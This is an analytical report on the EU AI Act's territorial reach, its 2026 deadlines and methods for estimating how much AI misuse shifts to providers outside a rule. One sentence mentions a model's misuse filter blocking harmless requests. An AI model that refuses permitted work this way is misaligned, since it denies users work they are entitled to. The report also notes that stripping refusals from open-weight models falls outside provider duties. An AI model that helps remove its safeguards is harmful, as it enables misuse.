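
The EU AI Act usually reaches foreign providers because they sell in Europe. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, the Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. A system is a finished application such as a chatbot, and a general-purpose model is the multi-purpose component it is built on. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market once people in the Union can get it through an API, a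 download, a cloud service or an application. Most model providers based outside the Union must also appoint a representative there before placing a model on its market.

The Act can also cover a foreign company that sells nothing in Europe, if someone there uses its AI system's output. The European Commission's *Recital 22*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the example of a European company that hires a contractor abroad to run a high-risk AI system on data from Europe and send back the results. A bank in Paris could have its loan applications scored this way. The stated reason for covering such cases is to prevent circumvention of the Act.

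The recital is narrower than Article 2. The article covers output that "is used in the Union", while the recital refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", which would exempt a foreign company that never meant its results to reach Europe. The rule on output also applies only to AI systems, not to models. If the contractor's system runs on another developer's general-purpose model, that developer has no obligations under the Act unless the model itself is on the European market.

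Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, looked for ways companies could obey the letter of the Act but defeat its purpose. For example, the contractor could have an employee read the system's recommendation and make the final decision, then argue that the bank had received a human judgement rather than AI output. Yew and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and they found little documented avoidance of any kind. A court might well reject the argument, given the recital's wording on circumvention.

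### The duties in force in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU postponed a large part of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The dates in the table come from the regulation, the law firm Cooley's briefing *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and the Commission's FAQ.

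| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | February 2025 |
| Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary for general-purpose models | August 2025 (August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Risk assessment, incident reporting and security for the most capable models | August 2025 (August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
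| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for older systems) |
| Ban on AI-generated child abuse material and on sexual images of real people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems, for example in hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

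The outsourcing example in Recital 22 therefore has little force yet, because the contractor's high-risk duties do not start for another year.

The duties on providers of the most capable models matter most for limiting misuse. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, even if the weights are free to download. The Commission has been able to fine model providers only since 2 August 2026, so it has had four months to show how strictly it will enforce these duties.

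### How the Act compares with a border adjustment

Like the EU's carbon charge on imports, the Act applies according to where a company sells, so European providers and their foreign competitors face the same duties. The carbon charge covers steel but not cars made from it, so a manufacturer can avoid the charge by making the car abroad. Recital 22 of the Act closes the equivalent gap for AI systems by covering their output.

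The Act is harder to enforce against foreign AI providers than a rule on imported goods, because customs officers can hold a shipment of cement at the port but have no way to hold a request to a server in another country. The Commission therefore depends on foreign providers having something to lose in Europe. Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue are a serious threat to a company with European business, but not to one without it.

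The carbon charge also rises with a producer's emissions, whereas a provider that meets its duties under the AI Act pays nothing for the harm its systems still cause.

### Comply everywhere, comply in Europe or stay away

A foreign provider's choice depends on four amounts. Let V be its profit from Europe before the rule, L the cost of meeting the rule for European customers, S the extra cost of keeping a separate European version, and W the extra cost of applying the rule to everyone else, including lost sales. The provider does best to stay away if

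V < L + (the smaller of S and W)

Otherwise it should comply everywhere if W is smaller than S, and only in Europe if S is smaller than W.

Suppose V is 100, L is 20, S is 30 and W is 10. Complying everywhere leaves a profit of 70. If the rule annoys customers so much that W rises to 50, a separate European version is more profitable and leaves 50. If Europe were also worth only 40, both options would lose money and the provider would withhold the product.

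All three responses have happened, but no well-documented case of any of them can be put down to the AI Act.

In a summary of their research on AI regulation, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note that the standard example of a company applying an EU rule everywhere is Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after the EU required them. The closest equivalent under the AI Act is the published summary of a model's training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) evaluates summaries that providers have already published, which people outside the EU can read as easily as people in it. This effect abroad is small, since a summary does not make a model any safer.

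OpenAI complied locally in 2023 when it changed ChatGPT for users in Italy, but it did so because of privacy law, not the AI Act. Providers could easily follow the AI Act's rules on chatbot notices in Europe alone by using location to show the notices only to users there.

Products withheld from the EU have received the most attention. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) cites a Guardian report of July 2024 that Meta had dropped the EU release of an advanced model. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple have kept new AI models out of Europe or released them there late, and that the companies blamed unclear law. They do not report which law the companies meant. Meta's decision came shortly before the AI Act entered into force and a year before any duties on model providers applied, so the Act could have contributed only through what Meta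 expected of it. The EU's privacy law and its Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, were already binding.

OpenAI's chief executive had said in May 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, that the company might leave the EU. It didn't.

If a company does withhold a model because of the Act, some Europeans will still get it, as with any other block.

### The Brussels effect as negative leakage

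The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU standards through companies that follow them in countries where they have no legal force. When the standard makes a product safer, this is negative leakage, and it could reduce harm more than the rule does within the EU. For example, if a provider's safeguard cuts expected harm in Europe by 10 units and 4 units reappear at providers outside the rule, the net reduction is 6 units. If the provider also applies the safeguard to customers elsewhere, who do four times as much harm as its European customers, harm falls by another 40 units and the net reduction is 46.

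*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) attributes the effect Bradford describes to the size of the EU's market and the strictness of its rules. In the terms used above, V must be large enough to keep the company in Europe, and W must be smaller than S. The EU's rule must also be at least as strict as everyone else's, so that a product made for Europe is legal elsewhere. Finally, the company must be unable to escape the rule by moving. The Act meets this condition by regulating sales.

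Lancieri and colleagues add that other governments must not push hard in the opposite direction. In January 2025 the American government rescinded several AI safety measures and told its agencies to remove "ideological bias" from AI regulation. A safeguard that meets EU requirements could therefore cause a company trouble with the American government, and that risk raises W.

Whether W is smaller than S depends on the duty. If a developer sells the same model everywhere, testing it before release also benefits customers outside Europe at no extra cost. A strict misuse filter, however, blocks some harmless requests, as Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 did. The developer loses sales wherever it applies such a filter, and it can easily turn the filter off outside Europe. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for testing and paperwork, and weakest for safeguards that customers notice.

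There is little sign of the effect in AI so far, and Lancieri and colleagues think it unlikely in the short to medium term. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face for references to the Act in about 4.2 million documentation pages, a million discussions and 73 million notes on changes. Only 2,000 of the documentation pages matched, and many of those were false matches, partly because the search term "AIA" is also the code for a language called Arosi. The pages that did refer to the Act mostly contained claims of compliance or named who was responsible for it, without explaining how anyone had complied.

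This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many models on the site are too small to count as general-purpose models under the Commission's guidelines, and a developer can comply without mentioning the law. The search also ended in September 2026, soon after the Commission gained its power to fine. The study does suggest that the Act had not yet changed how most people who share models describe them.

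According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that providers can use to show compliance with the AI Act. Meta is still bound by the Act, and the European Commission has non-signatories report how they intend to comply.

*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* also objects that Bradford treats companies' compliance as evidence that European values deserve to prevail, when the companies may only be managing risk. The motive matters to an estimate of leakage mainly because it affects how long the benefit lasts. A company that applied a European safeguard everywhere to avoid paying for a second version of its product will stop doing so once a second version becomes cheap.

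### Do strict rules drive developers away?

AI companies often predict the opposite of the Brussels effect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. It also cites a survey in which 43% of British founders were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the country. The survey is weak evidence about the Act's effects, because Britain is outside the EU and founders who consider moving may not move.

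Lancieri and colleagues describe the relationship between governments and companies as a game. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its enforcement, for example to conduct abroad. A company can also leave the market, as Google and Meta left China over censorship. Because governments compete for investment, a company can use one country's offer to bargain for weaker rules in another.

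Companies can therefore weaken a rule without relocating. Lancieri and colleagues say that the French developer Mistral partly succeeded in doing this in the EU, and that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator to block enforcement. The delay of the high-risk duties could be another case, since Cooley reports that industry and member states had raised serious concerns about the timetable. But the missing standards were also a real problem, and it's unclear from the delay alone whether they or those concerns mattered more.

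A leakage rate would not measure this kind of influence. If a government drops a safeguard because developers threaten to leave, measured leakage is zero because nobody leaves, but the safeguard's whole benefit is lost.

Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a trade-off between this kind of arbitrage and a fragmented world in which every country has its own rules. Groups of countries with similar interests might agree on common rules, which would give companies fewer opportunities to play countries off against each other. But Lancieri expects international rivalry to hinder such agreements.

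Abiri attacks the case for deregulation more directly. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. This belief depends on the assumptions that a technological lead lasts, that safety rules slow developers down severely, and that racing ahead makes the country safer.

Abiri relies partly on Bradford to assess whether rules slow developers down. Bradford blames Europe's weak technology industry mainly on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. If that is right, weakening the AI Act would bring few developers back. Abiri also points out that China, the rival that American companies usually mention, has binding AI rules. A mandatory security assessment there delayed Baidu's Ernie Bot by about six months.

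Abiri's evidence that regulation helps innovation is less convincing. One example is a British scheme in which financial start-ups test products under a regulator's supervision. Those that completed testing raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but those firms were probably more promising to begin with.

If rivals catch up within months, as Abiri argues, a country gains little by giving up safety rules for speed. But it also gains little time by keeping a dangerous capability out of its own developers' products. Abiri concludes that countries need stronger rules. Unless those rules also bind foreign developers, AI use will leak to providers they don't cover.

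The cost of complying could still discourage small companies. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. A large developer could easily absorb €400,000, but a start-up might launch elsewhere first.

### When the developer moves and when the user moves

The Act still applies to a developer that moves its headquarters, as long as it keeps selling in Europe. The table shows how different moves affect the protection of people in Europe.

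| Who moves | What changes | Does the Act still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Moves its headquarters abroad and keeps selling in Europe | Yes, and it usually needs a European representative |
| Developer | Trains its models abroad and sells them in Europe | Yes, with some doubt about copyright |
| Developer | Stops offering its model in Europe | No, unless somebody in Europe uses its systems' output |
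| User | Switches to a foreign provider that sells in Europe | Yes |
| User | Switches to a foreign service that does not seek European customers | Probably not, and enforcement is unlikely |
| User | Runs downloaded weights privately | The developer has duties, but a purely personal user has none |

Every model provider must have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), another recital extends this duty to training outside the Union, but the point is legally unsettled. A developer that moves its training abroad might therefore escape part of this duty, but would still have to meet the rest of the Act's requirements.

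When a developer moves out of Europe, Europe can lose jobs and tax revenue without users losing any protection, so counting departing companies does not measure leaked use. Switching to a foreign provider is not always leakage either. If a customer in Madrid leaves an American chatbot for a Chinese one that is also on the European market, both providers owe the same kinds of duties, and no use has leaked as long as the Commission can enforce those duties against the Chinese company.

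A developer that supplies models to other businesses can also avoid its duties for a model by explicitly excluding distribution on the EU market, according to PPC Land. An exclusion in a contract can change who is legally responsible, but it does not stop someone in Europe from obtaining the model.

### What the Act cannot reach

The Act imposes no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. It does cover a European company that runs a downloaded model for its business, but a regulator may have no way of knowing that the company is running it.

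People who modify open-weight models mostly escape the duties on model providers. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who retrains a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so somebody who does this and publishes the result would not normally owe those duties.

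The ban on sexual images that took effect on 2 December has a similar gap. It requires providers, including those of open-source systems, to take reasonable measures against foreseeable misuse. But the Act's duties do not extend to someone who makes such images for private use with a downloaded model. Prosecutors would have to rely on criminal law, which the Omnibus leaves in place.

The Act is also weak against foreign companies that do not seek European customers. If a European finds and uses such a company's service, Article 2 read literally might cover the output, but Recital 22 would require the company to have intended its output for Europe, which it did not. Even if a court decided that the Act applied, the company might have no European revenue, staff or representative through which the Commission could collect a fine.

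## Estimating net risk reduction in a scenario analysis

None of the cases so far gives a leakage rate that a government could apply to its next AI rule. The measurements cover only weeks or months, the most precise ones come from other markets, and nobody has measured leaked harm directly. An analyst can still use the evidence in a scenario analysis, which estimates a rule's effect under several sets of assumptions rather than forecasting a single result.

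### The steps

1. Forecast what would happen without the rule, and decide whose harm to count.
2. Divide users into groups by purpose and by the harm they do per unit of use.
3. For each group, estimate unreached use, circumvention, substitution and cessation, along with the use that stays and complies.
4. Set relative harm for each group and destination.
5. Calculate the gross and net reductions, then repeat the calculation with other plausible inputs.
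6. Report the range of results and the break-even points, which are the input values at which the net reduction is zero.

### The no-rule baseline

The baseline is a forecast of what would happen without the rule, and it rarely matches conditions on the day the rule starts. The UK government's *Additionality Guide*, a 2008 manual for appraising housing, business support and other regeneration projects, requires a robust justification from anyone who assumes that nothing would change without the project. That assumption would nearly always be wrong for AI. Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel rose from 11% to 29% between April and June 2026. An analyst who kept the baseline at 11% would attribute the whole rise to any rule that began in May.

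The guide's formula subtracts the baseline explicitly. For a project that creates jobs, it is

net jobs = J × (1 − L) × (1 − D) × (1 − S) × M − (the same product for the baseline)

J is the number of jobs. L is the share that goes to people outside the target group, which the guide calls leakage. D is displacement, the share offset by job losses elsewhere in the area. Leakage in AI policy is closer to D than to L. S is the share for which an employer replaces one worker with another to get public money. M is a multiplier for the further jobs that local spending supports.

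In one of the guide's examples, a business-support project leads to 500 jobs. A tenth go to outsiders, displacement cancels half of the rest, and the multiplier is 1.15, which leaves 259. Without the project there would have been 80 jobs, or 41 after the same adjustments. The project therefore adds 218 jobs, fewer than half of the 500 its managers could claim.

The government has since withdrawn the Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide*, and its web page describes it as no longer current. Officials still use the method, though. Housing research published by the UK government (2023) describes additionality as the way to convert gross effects into net ones.

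### The boundary

Whether a policy appears to work can depend on the area within which displacement is counted. Evaluators of City Challenge, an English regeneration programme, estimated that 17% of the activity at its development schemes had displaced other activity inside the programme's own areas. The figure rose to 38% when they counted displacement across the whole district, 71% for the county and 91% for the UK. The schemes could therefore be a success for a city but nearly useless for the country as a whole.

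*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's general manual for appraising public projects, limits appraisals to effects on UK society. That is too narrow for AI misuse. If a fraudster switches to a foreign model, a British analysis would count only the victims in Britain. It is better to count harm worldwide and report the national part separately.

The manual also sets a ten-year time horizon for regulations. Few estimates about AI will hold for even one year, so an analyst should calculate the net reduction separately for shorter periods, perhaps six months each, and add up the results.

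### Dividing the users

How likely users are to move is probably related to how much harm they do. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, career criminals are more likely to look for new opportunities than to give up, while opportunists are more likely to stop because learning new methods isn't worth the effort. An AI rule might similarly stop someone who tries a scam only because a chatbot makes it easy, but lead a professional fraudster to switch providers.

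Providers cannot observe users' purposes. They can approximate them from banned accounts and flagged requests, but this will miss careful offenders. Even roughly dividing users into two groups by purpose is much better than not dividing them, and further groups help only if the analyst has a reason to give them different inputs.

### What the cases can supply

The table matches each input to the case that informs it.

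| Input | Case and figure | How far it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Unreached use | Age-check laws: 49% of time on adult sites | The method transfers, but the share has to come from the AI market |
| Circumvention | Age-check laws: 59% of earlier use at complying sites | A guide to blocks by location, but not to rules that leave the service open |
| Substitution by ordinary users | Fable 5 suspension: 0–72% of labelled work | The right market, but only for 19 days and with other Claude models still available |
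| Cessation | Age-check laws: 21% of earlier use at complying sites | Weak, because people who need a tool for work have more reason to replace it |
| Behaviour of the most harmful users | Dutch gambling: illegal sites have 5–9% of players and 41–47% of spending | Suggests that they leave more often, but gives no rate |
| Capability at the destination | Kimi K3: 0 to 0.6 of the best American models' results | Good for cyberattacks, but out of date within months |
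| Harm the old provider prevented | None | Only the provider could estimate it |
| Effect of wider coverage | Carbon models: 4.7 points less leakage per extra tenth of emissions covered | Direction only |
| Negative leakage | Fable 5's new filter, EU AI Act | Plausible, but nobody has measured it |
| Preparation before the start | Age-check laws: a difference of 0.05 minutes a week for Pornhub | Weak, because people cannot store up browsing |

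The evidence is thinnest for the most harmful users and for the harm that providers already prevent, which are the inputs that matter most.

The UK government's 2008 guide ranks evidence. Research done for the project in question is best, and figures from earlier evaluations are good if the analyst allows for differences in place, time and policy. A standard value is adequate only if the analyst explains the choice, so copying the 59% for adult sites into an analysis of an AI rule without explanation would be inadequate.

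### An example with two groups

In this hypothetical example, the providers that a rule will cover handle 100 units of use a month. Ordinary users account for 95 units, with an expected harm of 0.1 per unit, and malicious users account for 5, with an expected harm of 10 per unit. The rule drives away 10% of the ordinary use and all of the malicious use. Half of the displaced ordinary use moves elsewhere and is as harmful as before. Of the malicious use, 80% moves elsewhere, but weaker models there reduce its expected harm to 6 per unit.

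| | Ordinary | Malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units before the rule | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harm before the rule | 9.5 | 50 | 59.5 |
| Units that leave | 9.5 | 5 | 14.5 |
| Gross reduction | 0.95 | 50 | 50.95 |
| Units that reappear | 4.75 | 4 | 8.75 |
| Leaked harm | 0.475 | 24 | 24.475 |
| Net reduction | 0.475 | 26 | 26.475 |

The net reduction is about 26.5, or 44% of the original harm. The bound providers' own records would show a fall of 86%.

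Neither percentage accounts for unreached use. If providers outside the rule had already had the same amount and mix of use, total harm would have started at 119 units, and the rule would have removed 22% of it.

The result depends almost entirely on the five malicious units. If every ordinary user who left had found another model, the net reduction would have been less than half a unit smaller. An analyst with a limited budget should therefore spend little of it on tracking where ordinary users go, even though they are by far the easiest to study.

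### Why one leakage rate is not enough

Forest carbon credits show the appeal and drawbacks of a single leakage rate. A landowner who fells fewer trees can earn credits for the carbon that the spared trees keep storing, but timber buyers may then get their wood from other forests. Registries, which issue the credits, deduct a percentage for this leakage. One registry, ACR, deducts 30%, so a project that would otherwise earn 100 credits gets 70.

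In *A globally relevant data-driven assessment of carbon leakage from forestry*, Daigneault, Sohngen and colleagues (2025) modelled leakage from several kinds of project. Leakage varied with the type of project and forest, the region, the period and how widely landowners adopted the practice. In *New research on forest carbon leakage supports ACR’s approach*, Krapfl, ACR's director of forestry, used their results to calculate American averages of 29.6% for projects that let trees grow longer before felling and −0.8% for projects that set forest aside.

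Krapfl concludes that deducting 30% from every project's credits is conservative. That is reasonable for the total, although the registry is judging its own rule. For individual projects, the deduction can be badly wrong. A project with no leakage loses the same share of its credits as one with 60% leakage, so the flat rate favours landowners whose projects leak most.

Daigneault and colleagues also found that harvest leakage, the extra felling in other forests, is a poor proxy for carbon leakage. Harvest leakage was nearly always positive, but some projects had negative carbon leakage.

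An analyst of AI rules would make the same mistake by deducting a leakage rate based on use. In the example above, 14.5 units left and 8.75 of them reappeared, a rate of 60%. Deducting 60% from the gross reduction gives a net reduction of about 20 instead of 26.5. If the leaked malicious use were twice as harmful, at 12 per unit, the true net reduction would be only about 2.5, but this method would still give 20.

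### Break-even points

If each malicious unit does as much harm after moving as before, 10 instead of 6, the net reduction falls to 10.5. At 13 it is −1.5, which means that the rule has made things worse. To find the break-even point, subtract the leaked ordinary harm from the gross reduction and divide by the four malicious units that reappear:

(50.95 − 0.475) / 4 ≈ 12.6

The Green Book calls this a switching value and requires appraisers to calculate one for their preferred option and to test how sensitive the results are to the main assumptions.

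The break-even point depends on how many malicious users reappear. If s is the share of malicious use that reappears and h is its harm per unit, the net reduction is zero when

s × h ≈ 10.1

The break-even harm is about 20 per unit if half of the malicious use reappears, and about 10.1, just above the original harm of 10, if all of it does. The rule can therefore increase total harm only if malicious use does more harm per unit after it moves, regardless of how much of it moves. Two experts who disagree about whether 50% or 100% of malicious users would find another model could still agree that the rule helps, if both think the other models are less useful to an attacker.

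Whether the rule drives away all malicious use matters less. If it drove away only half, the net reduction would be about half as large (13.5), but the break-even harm would hardly change (12.7).

Break-even points also help with effects that are hard to value, because readers can judge whether a break-even point is plausible without estimating the value of a student's essay or a company's software. The rule ends 4.75 units of ordinary use, and the formula leaves out the benefits of that use. Under the starting assumptions, the lost benefits outweigh the net reduction in harm only if each of those units was worth more than 5.6 units of harm avoided, which is 56 times the harm that an ordinary unit does. If malicious use is as harmful after moving as before, the threshold falls to 2.2.

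### Turning the inputs into scenarios

A scenario should describe a change in the world and alter the inputs that the change would affect. The gross reduction is 50.95 in every row of the table, and the figures for ordinary users stay the same.

| Scenario | Malicious use that reappears | Harm per malicious unit there | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 80% | 6 | 26.5 |
| Capability gap narrows | 80% | 10 | 10.5 |
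| Capability gap closes | 80% | 13 | −1.5 |
| More jurisdictions join | 40% | 6 | 38.5 |
| More jurisdictions join and the gap closes | 40% | 13 | 24.5 |
| Resale is policed | 80% | 5 | 30.5 |
| Users stock up before the rule starts | 95% | 6 | 22.0 |

Harm at the destination can exceed the original 10 because the old provider had been preventing some of it. Suppose that its safeguards stopped a quarter of the potential harm and that the destination has none. Under the formula for open-weight models, a model 45% as useful to an attacker as the restricted one gives a harm of 6, one 75% as useful gives 10, and one 97.5% as useful gives 13. The rule breaks even when the model is about 95% as useful. As open-weight models improve, an unchanged rule could reduce harm in its first year and increase it in its second, which is a reason to set a review date.

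Wider participation protects the result more than any other change in the table. With 40% of malicious use reappearing, the break-even harm is about 25 per unit, so even a destination model as good as the restricted one does not cancel the benefit. However, the 40% is an assumption, and the true figure could be close to 80% if the one country that stays out has an excellent model and welcomes foreign customers. The table also omits the rule's effects on users in the countries that join, whom an analyst would add as further groups.

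Whether closing resellers reduces harm depends on how much harm resale and open-weight users each do, which the average doesn't show. In the table, one of the four malicious units that reappear uses the original model through a reseller and does 9 units of harm, while the other three use open-weight models and do 5 each. The average is 6. If the police close the resellers and that one user also switches to an open-weight model, the average falls to 5. If instead the original developer's filters still limit the reseller's customer to 3 units of harm, and the open-weight users do 7 each, the average is also 6, but closing the resellers raises it to 7 and cuts the net reduction to 22.5.

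An analyst who is willing to assign probabilities can also calculate the expected net reduction. If harm at the destination will be either 6 or 13, the expected net reduction is positive unless the chance of 13 exceeds about 95%. This result depends on 13 being the worst case. If the bad outcome is 50, which could happen if the old provider had been preventing 90% of the harm, a 15% chance of it would cancel the expected benefit. The UK government warns appraisers that ordinary ranges often fail to capture rare and extreme outcomes of this kind, and gives a pandemic as an example.

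It is unclear whether any published scenario study of an AI rule estimates how much AI use the rule would displace. Ansari matches 20 ways of governing AI use with four scenarios: domestic regulation, agreements between countries, self-regulation by industry, and control by cloud companies and marketplaces. This can help an analyst judge which controls a cloud company could apply, but not how many of its customers would leave. Ansari also cites Gomes, who argues that restricting open-weight models without governing hardware simply displaces risk, but Gomes's prediction doesn't include a rate of displacement.

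### When people prepare for a rule

Governments often announce a rule months before it takes effect, and in that time people may download weights, open extra accounts or bring a harmful project forward. Models already on the EU market in August 2025 got two more years to meet the AI Act's duties, so developers also had a reason to release early.

Preparation matters most when people can store what the rule restricts. A ban on publishing certain weights encourages more preparation than a ban on serving certain customers, because people can download weights in advance and use them indefinitely, but they can't stockpile future access to a hosted model such as Claude.

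Suppose that in the example malicious use rises from 5 to 7 units in the last month before the rule takes effect, causing 20 extra units of harm. People also use that month to set up alternatives, so 95% of malicious use reappears afterwards instead of 80%. The rule then reduces harm by 22 units a month, so the 20 extra units offset nearly all of the first month's reduction.

The rush also distorts the measurement. An analyst who used that last month as the baseline would find a gross reduction of about 71 instead of 51, and would overstate the net reduction by the same 20. The baseline should therefore predate the announcement, and the extra harm during the rush should count against the rule.

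There is little evidence on how large these effects are for AI. The Italian order of 2023 and the American order of June 2026 can't be used to measure them because both came with almost no warning. Surprise prevents a rush, but it also leaves ordinary customers no time to adapt and researchers no time to collect data. A government could instead apply a rule to all weights that developers publish after the announcement date, and start the penalties later. People could still download weights that were already public.

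### Checking the forecast afterwards

Once a rule has started, analysts can test the forecast with a method from research on crime. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient, which compares three areas. The target area is where the police act, the buffer area is where offenders would most likely go instead, and the control area shows the general trend in crime. Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, give the formula as

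WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A, B and C are the numbers of crimes in the target, buffer and control areas, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after.

Suppose that crimes fall from 200 to 90 in the target area and from 1,000 to 900 in the control area, but rise from 100 to 108 in the buffer. Since crime was falling by a tenth everywhere, there would have been 180 crimes in the target area and 90 in the buffer without the police operation. The operation therefore prevented 90 crimes in the target area and displaced 18 into the buffer, which gives a quotient of −0.2. Ignoring the control area would give an estimate of 8 crimes displaced for 110 prevented, or 7%.

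When crime in the target area falls relative to the control area, the quotient is the leakage rate with its sign reversed. A value between 0 and −1 means some crime moved, but less than the police prevented, and a value below −1 means the operation did more harm than good. A positive value means crime fell in the buffer too, which is negative leakage. Ratcliffe and Breen found this in Camden, New Jersey, after the police sent extra patrols to the worst areas in 2005.

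They also explain why the choice of buffer matters. A ring of equal width around the target may include streets beyond a river or a busy road where the offenders would never have gone, and crimes there then distort the result. The buffer for an AI rule would be the models and resellers that displaced users are most likely to choose. If it included every open-weight model, new use from a popular launch such as GLM-5.2's could be mistaken for leakage.

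Finding a control group is harder, because the same models are sold nearly everywhere and news of a rule spreads. The best choice is probably customers in a country or industry the rule doesn't affect. The quotient also weights all crimes equally, so for AI it would have to use expected harm, or at least a count of the misuse the rule is meant to prevent.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement appeared in 26% of 572 tests, and crime also fell beyond the target in 27%. Offenders switched to a different method, which is the closest parallel to switching AI models, in 22% of the 49 tests for it. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the effects, less crime moved to nearby places,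 on average, than was prevented.

The 26% shows how often researchers saw any displacement, not how much crime moved, so it is not a leakage rate. It is probably also too optimistic for AI, because a fraudster can try another model in minutes, while a burglar who moves has to learn a new neighbourhood. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing acknowledges that some displacement goes undetected when offenders move to places that supply no data or turn to crimes such as internet fraud. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home is at least as hard to observe.

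### Are the inputs only guesses?

The 80% and the 6 in the example are invented, and in a real analysis such figures would come from a handful of loosely related cases. Asking people close to a project doesn't necessarily help. When evaluators asked how much of City Challenge's housing work would have happened anyway, managers' answers averaged 41% and beneficiaries' answers averaged 10%.

But an analyst who leaves leakage out is also guessing, because that assumes leakage is zero, and there is hardly any evidence for that. It is more useful to ask whether the guesses change the decision. If the analyst thinks harm at the destination could be anywhere from 4 to 11 per unit, the net reduction is between 6 and 34, so the rule reduces harm throughout that range. If the analyst's range is 4 to 20, the analysis can't settle whether the rule helps, but it does show that harm at the destination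 is the estimate that most needs better evidence.

People also tend to guess in their own favour. The UK government requires appraisers to lower their estimates of a project's benefits to correct for optimism, ideally by as much as earlier forecasts overstated them. AI regulators don't yet have a record of past forecasting errors, and will only get one if they publish their forecasts and check them against what happened.

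Cautious defaults are another protection. Under the Green Book, appraisers normally have to assume that every job a project creates takes a worker from another job, unless they have compelling evidence otherwise and the approval of their organisation's chief economist. A regulator could likewise assume that all malicious users reappear elsewhere unless somebody shows otherwise. In the example, this assumption lowers the net reduction from 26.5 to 20.5, and the rule still looks worthwhile.

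None of this protects against an error in the structure of the analysis. If the analyst has overlooked a group of users or a destination, varying the other inputs will not reveal the omission, and the range of results will look more trustworthy than it is.

### Do leakage estimates only help opponents of regulation?

Opponents of regulation like the leakage argument because they can use it against any unilateral rule. A rule seems pointless if users will simply go elsewhere. If a government published the two-group example as a forecast, opponents could say that the government itself expects four in five malicious users to carry on as before.

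Police forces have faced the same argument for decades. Ratcliffe and Breen describe a common belief that crime displacement is inevitable and cancels any gain, and they say it persists partly because researchers have lacked good tools and a public voice. When researchers did measure displacement, the results mostly contradicted this belief. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing now encourages officers to learn this research so they can answer critics.

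Measurements for AI may turn out worse. If they show that a rule increases harm, the critics would be right about that rule, and a government would do better to find out than to keep it. High leakage is as much an argument for persuading more countries to join as for having no rule. In the example, having more countries join raises the net reduction from 26.5 to 38.5.

To avoid misleading readers, regulators should report the net reduction first, since "harm falls by 44%" and "80% of malicious users reappear" describe the same forecast. They should also include negative leakage (the spread of safeguards elsewhere) where there is evidence for it. Counting only the harm that moves away will bias their estimates against regulation.

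The objection is strongest against requiring a reliable leakage rate before any rule can start. Much of the evidence can only come from rules in force, so this requirement would block rules indefinitely. A government could start with a narrow or temporary rule and measure what happens, although a short trial will understate leakage if people need time to find alternatives.

### Data to collect before a rule starts

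Researchers can't reconstruct most of this information later, and they should start collecting it before the announcement if they can.

- Monthly use by each customer group at the providers the rule will bind, for long enough to show the trend.
- The same figures for the likeliest destinations, including marketplaces, hosts of open-weight models and foreign providers, as well as downloads of weights.
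- Use in a comparison group that the rule will not affect.
- A panel of people and companies who agree to record which AI services they use, with their true location.
- The price of resold access, because a jump after the rule starts would suggest that customers are moving there.
- Account bans, with the reason and an estimate of the harm each one prevented.
- The models that investigators find behind actual frauds and attacks.
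- Tests of how useful the likely destination models are for the harm in question, with their safeguards off, repeated every few months.
- The number of harmless requests and customers that the bound providers turn away.

Panel data will mostly cover ordinary users. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, a panel of 6,000 people, the size of the Dutch one, will more likely than not contain none. The analyst has to rely on data from bans and investigations to study malicious users, and these data over-represent people who get caught.

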